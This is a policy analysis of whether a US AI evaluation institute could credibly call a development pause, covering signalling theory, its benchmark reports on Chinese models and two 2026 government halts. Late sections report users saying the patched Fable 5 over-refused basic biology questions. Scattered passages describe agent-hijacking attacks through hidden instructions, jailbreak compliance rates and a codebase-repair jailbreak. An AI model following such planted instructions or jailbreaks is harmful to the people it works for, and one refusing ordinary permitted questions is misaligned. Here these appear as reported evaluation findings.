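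Knowing about the bias can make this worse. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) analyses a decision-maker who hears nothing from an expert. If she knows he likes to exaggerate upwards, she suspects he is hiding a low figure, which is a mistake if he is silent because he has no information. A public that knows an institute leans towards industry could similarly suspect it of hiding bad results when its staff had never tested the model. The institute could prevent this by publishing a list of the models it has tested, even if it kept the results secret.

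### Why biased advice can be useful

Political scientists have long argued that a biased adviser can be worth hearing. In 1985 Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker with imperfect advisers should, under certain reasonable conditions, seek advice biased towards what she already favours. His result doesn't require biased advice to be cheaper or valuable in itself. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied Calvert's reasoning to foreign policy. Myers explained that when an adviser who usually likes a policy warns against it, the warning alerts the leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's warning can't.

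*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) turns Calvert's idea into a game that resembles a pause call. An adviser knows a project's value and can say only yes or no. He says yes when that value plus his own leaning is above zero, so his leaning sets his threshold, much as w does for the institute.

Suppose the value of a pause is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. An adviser with no leaning says yes when the value is above 0, so the listener should expect a value of 5 after a yes and −5 after a no. If he leans against pausing by 6 points, he says yes only when the value is above 6, so the average value is 8 after a yes but only −2 after a no. A listener who leans towards a pause by 3 points should then ignore his no, because she still values the pause at 3 − 2 = 1 on average. Likewise, silence from an institute that leans towards industry couldn't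 reassure a member of the public who leans towards a pause.

According to the two economists, a government that wants to learn the truth should pick an adviser who shares its own leaning. But if it also has to persuade a parliament that dislikes the project, it may do better with an adviser closer to parliament's view. The more hostile parliament is, the further the adviser's view should be from the government's own. Washington would face this choice if it wanted foreign developers to join a pause. An institute charged with American dominance suits an administration that wants advice from people who share its priorities, but it is badly placed to persuade those developers.

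Chinese developers might prefer an adviser of their own, but CAISSI has tested unreleased American models that few outsiders have seen. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser who shares her aims and another who knows more but is more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the like-minded one, because that helps keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she drops the informed adviser and goes back to the like-minded one. A foreign listener might likewise accept considerable bias in exchange for information, but only up to a point.

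### Cheap talk

In all these cases the adviser can say things without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a biased adviser ends up reporting only which broad category the truth falls into.

Suppose danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The public wants restrictions to match the danger, while the institute wants them one point milder. If people believed its exact figures, it would report a danger of 6 as 5. People would learn to add a point, so the institute would have to subtract another, and its exact figures would soon be uninformative.

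The institute can still use two words credibly, "low" and "high", if it uses "low" for everything below 7. The public responds to "low" with restrictions of 3.5, the middle of that range, and to "high" with restrictions of 8.5. When the danger is exactly 7, the institute would like restrictions of 6, which is equally far from 3.5 and 8.5, so it has no reason to move the boundary. With no bias, the boundary would be at 5. If the institute wanted restrictions 2.5 points below the danger level, the boundary would reach 10, and the public could learn nothing from its words.

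A pause call is this kind of coarse message, and so is silence. In the example, "low" covers any danger from zero to almost 7, so a slightly biased institute can truthfully give the all-clear when there is a serious problem.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a separate line of theory in which people can withhold evidence but can't fake it. An institute would move towards the second situation if it published test results that others could reproduce. CAISSI has moved the other way by ceasing to publish its research.

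### Advice from the other side

A foreign developer who hears an American pause call faces a problem that the political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied in wartime diplomacy. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) begins with the Falklands crisis of 1982, when the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's generals that Britain would fight. He was right, but they didn't believe him. He sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give the same warning if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Serbia's leaders could believe the warning because Russia was on their side and would have told them if NATO was likely to back down.

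Two cases can't prove a theory, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little. But the same logic applies to AI laboratories. A Chinese laboratory hearing CAISSI's warning is in the generals' position, and it would most readily believe a Chinese official who badly wanted Chinese laboratories to win.

Kydd argues that a neutral mediator who cares only about preventing war is not believable either, because he too has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight. If an international body devoted to preventing AI disasters replaced CAISSI, developers could likewise suspect it of exaggerating every danger. They would have less reason to suspect a body that also counts the ordinary cost of a pause, because it would have a reason not to call one needlessly. In the threshold formula, Kydd's mediator resembles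 an institute that sets C to zero, whereas the neutral institute with w = 0 acts only if it sees a risk of at least 5%.

### Paying to be believed

Kydd contrasts cheap talk with costly signals, which people believe because the act of sending them leaves the sender worse off. A state that mobilises its army in a crisis shows its resolve more convincingly than one that only announces it, because mobilising raises the risk of war.

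The threshold formula shows how much a sacrifice could add to a pause call. Suppose w = 1 and the other numbers are as before. If the institute calls for a general pause, a Chinese developer can conclude only that its officials put the danger above 1%. If Washington first stops American companies alone and accepts the full damage to the national lead, the developer can conclude by the same reasoning that officials put the danger above 15%. Stopping the companies would prove little if they were about to slow down anyway or kept training in secret, because the United States would then give up little of its lead.

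CAISI's staff would take a risk by calling a pause that hurt American companies, since those companies could withdraw access to their models and the White House might be angry. The staff might risk nothing by calling one that mainly hurt foreign rivals, and could even please their superiors. This is another reason for foreign listeners to look closely at which companies a pause would bind.

Politicians also sometimes gain credibility by acting against type. Richard Nixon had spent years opposing communism before he opened relations with communist China. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, argue that public support for a policy depends on the combination of the policy and the person proposing it. Voters don't know everything the government knows. When a left-wing leader proposes a right-wing reform, voters have less reason to suspect an ideological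 motive, so they are more likely to believe that circumstances require it.

According to the 1995 draft by Cukierman and Tommasi, such reversals are more likely when the change is large and rare, needs broad support, and has results far enough in the future that people have to judge the proposal by who is making it. A call for a pause meets all these conditions. The draft also finds that left-wing parties are more likely than right-wing parties to carry out extreme right-wing policies, while right-wing parties are more likely to carry out moderate ones. By analogy, a government known for promoting AI might be better able than a cautious one to win support for a drastic domestic pause.

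Such a government may, however, act very late. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China* (Cukierman and Tommasi 1997), another version of the paper, concludes that reversals tend to follow extreme and unlikely events, and so are rare. People could believe a call that came only after overwhelming evidence, but by then it might be too late to prevent the harm. The theory also fits presidents better than testing offices. It relies on costly signals, and the incumbent in its election model commits to a policy before voters decide whether to keep him. CAISSI's officials don't face voters, and their statements don't bind anyone else.

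Another limit of acting against type is that it can help only with disagreements about facts. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) distinguishes issues of information, where everyone could agree if they knew the facts, from issues of values, where agreement is impossible. If Americans and Chinese disagree about whether a model can help make a biological weapon, an unexpected call for a pause is good evidence. But it cannot settle how much risk is worth taking to cure diseases sooner, or which country should lead.

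### Beijing's answer to a slowdown call

Foreign listeners reasoned in roughly this way in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. Amodei was speaking for himself as the head of a leading American company, not for a body authorised to call a pause. But he called for a global slowdown and, in the same essay, asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

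*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said Amodei's essay was more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

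They had a reasonable case. A person who wanted to freeze the American lead would probably ask for chip restrictions, so the request makes that motive more likely. But a person who sincerely feared AI might ask for them too, because restrictions that slow China down reduce what America loses by pausing, which lowers L and makes a domestic-only pause easier to accept. Qi reports that Amodei said the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down. Chip controls could therefore make American companies more willing to pause, but also make Chinese companies less likely to believe them.

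American officials were meanwhile worrying that a domestic-only pause would weaken their country's position. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China. President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reported. The experts Qi interviewed thought that the calls to slow down and the refusals both served to preserve American dominance. The threshold formula shows how one motive could produce both positions, although the theory sounds impossible to disprove. Officials who want to protect a shrinking lead would oppose stopping American companies alone and favour stopping everyone.

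Still, these reactions are weak evidence of what Chinese developers believe. The Global Times chose whom to quote, and Beijing has its own reasons to keep its companies running, so it might well have dismissed the essay no matter who wrote it. The people quoted also risked little by doubting an American warning in public. China's minister of state security had recently urged faster work on a system for preventing AI security risks, so the government could distrust the source of the warning and still take the danger seriously.

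### What the arithmetic leaves out

The largest simplification is that a listener knows the institute's motives, or at least the possible motives and their odds. In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, voters don't fully know their leaders' ideology, so even an honest leader can't convey everything he knows. A foreign developer faces even more uncertainty, because w could change with a new president or a new director. He may also not know whether L is positive or negative, since that depends on whether American officials privately think their lead is growing or shrinking.

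The three institutes call pauses for 18%, 5% and 45% of models, so listeners could begin to tell them apart by counting pauses over repeated decisions. Suppose somebody thought the three types equally likely, and the institute then tested ten models without calling a pause. The chance that it was the industry-leaning type would now be 81%, even if nobody ever learned which models were dangerous. But officials would know that people were counting. A lead-freezing institute might call no pauses for years to build a reputation for restraint, then rely on that reputation when it made the one call that mattered most to its government.

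The formula also treats the home industry as a single company with a single lead. In practice, a pause could help one American firm and hurt another. Suppose the loss of 100 combines a gain of 30 for the market leader, whose product is already on sale, with a loss of 130 for the other firms. Officials who counted all the firms equally, with w = 1, would have a threshold of 15%. If they listened only to the leader, the threshold would be 2%, and if they listened only to the others, it would be 18%.

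In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised this suspicion at home about Amodei's essay. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks of AI worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal, which is some evidence that it did not serve only the leader. Their support is less reassuring to smaller companies, which could lose from a pause that all the largest ones wanted.

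## What the institute has published about American and Chinese models

The institute has no record of pause calls, so evidence of how it leans has to come from its other decisions. Its published assessments of AI models are the most useful evidence, since a pause call would rest on the same kind of test. Bias could enter through how staff measure a model, the choice of which models to test and which results to publish, or what officials say about the findings. Each of these needs a separate check, because a press release can misrepresent a well-run test.

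### From test scores to months behind

Since September 2025 the institute has published assessments of models from three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models). These developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In several of the assessments, the institute estimates how far the Chinese model trails the best American ones.

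In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models. CAISI (2026) ran it and American models on the same nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The strongest American model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Who built it | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | CAISI | 32% | 71% |
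| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | CAISI (private) | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | ARC Prize Foundation (semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real code | OpenAI | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Academic researchers | 90% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | OpenAI | 74% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | CAISI | 97% | 100% |
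| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | CAISI | 96% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | CAISI | 96% | 96% |

A simple average of these percentages would mislead, because some tests are much harder than others and not every older model has taken every test. CAISI instead borrows item response theory, a method that psychologists use to compare people who have sat exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

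p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher. Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. For the DeepSeek V4 estimate, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

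CAISI then scales the scores so that every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's, since 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, and about a 61% chance of solving one that DeepSeek V4 has a 10% chance of solving.

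CAISI converts the gap from points to months by plotting scores against release dates and finding when American models scored about the same as the Chinese model does now. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The lag therefore depends on how fast American models have been improving as well as on the size of the gap. If their scores had risen half as fast, the same 460-point gap would equal a lag of about sixteen months.

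The method's main weakness is that it gives each model a single score for overall ability. A model that is mediocre at everything could score 800, and so could one that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking. DeepSeek V4 is uneven in this way. It tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but solved fewer than half as many hacking puzzles.

Kimi K3, a Moonshot model from July 2026, also did better on general benchmarks than on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the answers of another model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would pass on a lot of general skill but little hacking skill. An official deciding whether a model could help with cyberattacks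 would need its hacking score rather than its overall lag in months.

### Hard tests and private tests

Three of the nine benchmarks account for most of DeepSeek V4's deficit. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by no more than 7 points on any of the others. If CAISI's weighting is applied to these nine benchmarks alone, those three make up half the total weight. CAISI built two of the three, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks in PortBench.

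A DeepSeek engineer might suspect that the institute picked tests to make V4 look bad, since DeepSeek's own results put it about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only two months old at the time.

There is also an innocent explanation. When two models both score above 90%, the test is too easy to separate them. Developers may also have trained their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. A private test avoids this problem, but outsiders cannot check it for flawed questions or unfair scoring.

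Two comparisons support the innocent explanation. DeepSeek V4 fell about as far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI did not create, as it did on PortBench. The institute's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gives scores for both PortBench and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that asks models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and 21% on ExploitBench, against 57%. The two benchmarks measure different skills, but GLM-5.2 came proportionally closer to Mythos Preview on PortBench, which is the opposite of what we would expect if CAISI had rigged its private test against Chinese models.

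CAISI also took precautions. It says it committed to its set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before it saw the results, but it did not post the list publicly beforehand, which would have let outsiders confirm this. Staff reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, and two of Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2, to check that they had set the models up properly. For the mathematics tests, they used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it, so their decision to use it suggests that they did not want the model to fail.

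The benchmarks change from one report to the next, however. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly. These changes don't consistently favour either country, but they make the lag harder to track over time. DeepSeek V4 had matched an eight-month-old American model, while GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap by two months, or the new mix of tests may have suited them better.

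### Safeguards on, safeguards off

A more serious objection is that CAISI changed the setup of the American models between tests in the GLM-5.2 report. Companies add system-level safeguards to their models, such as filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI tested the American models without these safeguards to measure what they could do, and with them to measure how well they resisted misuse. GLM-5.2 had no added safeguards in either case.

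Each choice makes sense by itself, since filters would hide what an American model can do, and a person who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filters with it. CAISI also explained the settings in an appendix. But together the choices make the American models look better than they are, because no ordinary customer could use a version of GPT-5.5 that was both as capable and as well protected as the report's results suggest.

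Even so, the report contains several good results for the Chinese model, GLM-5.2. None of the publicly known agent hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. It scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on three of nine capability benchmarks, though the differences were within the margin of error.

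GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI described the model's safeguards and security as "mixed".

CAISI had been much more critical of DeepSeek in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The contrast with GLM-5.2 suggests that CAISI's security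 tests can distinguish a weak Chinese model from a stronger one.

### Do outsiders get the same answers?

The best check on the institute's measurements is whether groups with other loyalties get similar results, and on hacking they do. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier. The Decoder reports that the British AI Security Institute had put the gap for open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The three estimates cover different models and dates, but they give no sign that CAISI exaggerates the American lead in hacking.

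Results from Z.ai and two allied governments are also consistent with CAISI's. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's result, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That implies a score below 27.2% for GLM-5.2, which CAISI had measured at 21% and a later test with the British institute put at 24%. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

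There is more disagreement about overall ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, whereas CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Since PortBench is private, Z.ai can't find out why. The 2.7% performance gap from the Stanford AI Index, which the Global Times cited, and the lag of eight months could both be right, because they are measured on different scales.

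The institute's record on measurement is good. Its staff tested Chinese models carefully, reported results that favoured those models, and got numbers that others could roughly match. A Chinese developer could fairly ask to see the private tests and object to how CAISI handled safeguards, but neither complaint gives much reason to think that staff would invent or hide a danger in a model they had tested.

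### Which models get a report

The institute's choice of subjects is much less balanced. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, counts five reports on Chinese open-weight models up to the summer of 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI published another on 17 September, assessing GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. Its authors work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

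The institute has published little about American models. The list of its updates on NIST's website includes a 2024 joint test with the British institute of a model before its release, when the American body was still called the AI Safety Institute. The list also mentions later work with leading American developers, including a search for vulnerabilities with OpenAI and Anthropic. In that work the companies were partners who could fix what the institute found. The list includes no report since the institute became CAISI in June 2025 that assesses an American model the way it assessed DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2.

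In May 2026, the institute reported a total of more than 40 evaluations. It had published only three reports on Chinese models by then, so most of its tests remained unpublished. Despite a June 2026 instruction to stop publishing research, it published three more reports on Chinese models between July and September.

Some of the imbalance has practical reasons. CAISI could lose its voluntary access to unreleased American models if it published every weakness it found, but it needs no permission to download an open-weight Chinese model. American developers also publish extensive documentation about their models, while Chinese developers do not, according to Just Security, so the public may learn more from a government report on a Chinese model.

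But these reasons don't explain why gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, appeared in the DeepSeek evaluation only for comparison. CAISI could have downloaded it as easily as any Chinese model and given it its own report. The more direct explanation is that the White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. CAISI presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a response to that plan. Following those instructions would produce a one-sided set of reports even if the staff had no prejudice.

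CAISI's GLM-5.2 report includes scores for three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to show how far GLM-5.2 was behind them. Someone worried about cyberattacks would notice in the same scores that Mythos Preview was the best at building attacks. Fasano and colleagues call it the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and Anthropic had considered it risky enough to limit its release to trusted defenders.

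*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint British and American test in July 2026, gives an even clearer example. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most successful completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

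These are good results for a country in a race, but for an office that might have to call a pause, they mean that the most dangerous models in the test were American. However, the institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did nothing to stop it and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it. A weaker model that anyone can run without restrictions may do more harm than a stronger one behind filters. Still, the two institutes' report on a Chinese model included strong evidence about what American models could do.

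Britain's institute had the opposite imbalance. Until 2026 it had published only on American systems, according to a Just Security article that criticises much of the AI policy world for scrutinising American models while giving China "a free pass". The two institutes' reports together give a fairer picture than either institute's alone.

Politicians also control when results come out. The same former official saw the institute test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The Commerce Department then held the results for months while its leaders hesitated. The delay shows that finished results can wait on political approval, though it doesn't fit a simple story in which Washington rushes out bad news about Chinese models. By contrast, CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July 2026, nine days after staff completed it, and the Kimi K3 results came out a week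 after the model did.

Judging by what it makes public, the institute fails the test of neutrality in the search in how it selects models. It may examine American models just as hard in private, but the public can infer little from its silence about any one of them.

### What officials made of the results

CAISI's announcement of its DeepSeek evaluation included a statement from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He described the evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He said this showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

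His statement went well beyond the results. CAISI had tested three models from one company, which could not show that foreign AI in general was dangerous, and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking later showed that even Chinese models differ from one another. DeepSeek was "far behind" only in some skills. In figures CAISI published in December 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5, but on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they scored 89.0% and 89.8%. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek had also released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the same week.

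The institute's own wording was sometimes imprecise too. One heading in the DeepSeek announcement said that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American models, but the evidence was a comparison with only one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini.

In May 2026 CAISI again compared DeepSeek's costs with those of a single American model, GPT-5.4 mini, the only one that met its criteria for similar performance and price. This time DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more, and CAISI wrote in the heading that it cost less than other models of similar capability. CAISI generalised from one comparison both times, once against DeepSeek and once in its favour, which looks more like a habit of overgeneralising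 than national bias.

The announcement also said that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, but the underlying rates were less dramatic. In one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Censorship is a legitimate concern for users of these models, but it has little to do with the dangers that would justify a pause.

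In its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, CAISI stressed that the model still lagged behind leading American ones. That was right for hacking and software. But Kimi K2 Thinking scored highest of all seven models on one mathematics contest, with 93.1% against 91.8% for GPT-5. The difference is less than one problem, so it proves little. Still, CAISI included the result only in the table and left it out of the written findings.

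By July 2026 the staff were writing more cautiously. They called GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. In the Kimi K3 report, UK AISI and CAISI warned that their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability was especially uncertain because it was based on one benchmark. Lutnick's message had changed less, and he responded to the Kimi K3 results by posting that the United States continued to lead in frontier AI.

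Others can also overstate the institute's findings. The former official who wrote in Just Security says CAISI has found that Chinese models' alignment with the Communist Party is deepening with every new model, in English as well as Mandarin. Yet CAISI had found Kimi K2 Thinking less censored in English than the older DeepSeek R1-0528, and about equally censored in Chinese. In the same article, the former official proposes using test results to support restrictions on Chinese models and taking direct action to "degrade" China's AI developers.

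The official framing is therefore the clearest sign of bias, and it comes more from the institute's political superiors than from its testers. Chinese developers would probably hear about a call for a pause from those superiors, so they could doubt the announcement even if they trusted the tests behind it.

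## The halts the US government sought from AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice told or asked American AI companies to stop something it thought dangerous. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In the autumn the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, reportedly asked leading companies to pause their research on cryptography. No public account attributes either decision to the institute. But the institute is part of the Commerce Department, which made the first, and both decisions show how American officials behave when both safety and the country's lead in AI are at stake.

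### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and went to a more limited group, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to give them information on carrying out a cyberattack. Their finding led to the government's order, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

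The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the release. It required the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no practical way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

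Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security without explaining the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and said they had given it only "verbal evidence". The technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said that the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a day later the government had still not publicly explained its concerns in any detail.

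On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that negotiations had produced "significant progress", and the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added guardrails against the problem Amazon's researchers had found. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. The new guardrails blocked some cybersecurity queries and passed them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 was also refusing basic biology questions.

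### Who gave the order

The Commerce Department used its export-control powers, which Greenberg Traurig calls the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. A US official confirmed that the department had issued the directive, and Lutnick signed the letter that began to undo it.

Any role CAISI played is not public. Anthropic said that "the US government" and the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but it did not name an American agency. CAISI is the most likely candidate, since it had an agreement with Anthropic for this kind of work. If its staff took part, they had a chance to object before the release. The order came only after another company's researchers had found a problem.

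Foreign developers may not care much about the difference between CAISI and the department above it. The secretary responsible for the order had also announced that "American AI dominates" when CAISI published its DeepSeek results. He would have overseen CAISI if it had called a pause in June.

Some of the authority over test results has also moved to the NSA. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes an executive order that tells several agencies to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments of those models with developers and researchers. Testers who found something alarming under those rules might need the NSA's consent before warning anyone outside government.

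### A pause that nobody announced

The second halt became public on 3 December, when The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that the request was already weeks old and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

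The pause was wider and began earlier than the first reports suggested. Anthropic had held back AI-powered cryptography work since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November, according to anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had themselves warned the NSA and the institute that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind code-breaking. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

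The government left most of this out of its public statement. On 2 December the White House cyber office (ONCD), the code-breaking agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged the country to upgrade its digital defences faster.

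In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They neither announced nor denied a pause.

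If VandeHei is right, the institute knew about the danger, but other agencies spoke about it. The institute's parent body, NIST, published a short statement on 3 December expressing confidence in its standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning codes designed to withstand a future quantum computer (NIST, 2026). Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, objected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. He wants NIST to speak for the government on such matters because much of the cryptography community distrusts the NSA.

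VandeHei says the NSA has the leading role because it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models. That claim seems too strong, given how closely the institute's hacking results have matched those of outside groups. It is more plausible for code-breaking, where the NSA has far more experience.

### Where each halt drew the line

| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
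| Who sought it | Commerce Department | NSA |
| Form | Binding order | Reported request |
| Companies | Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
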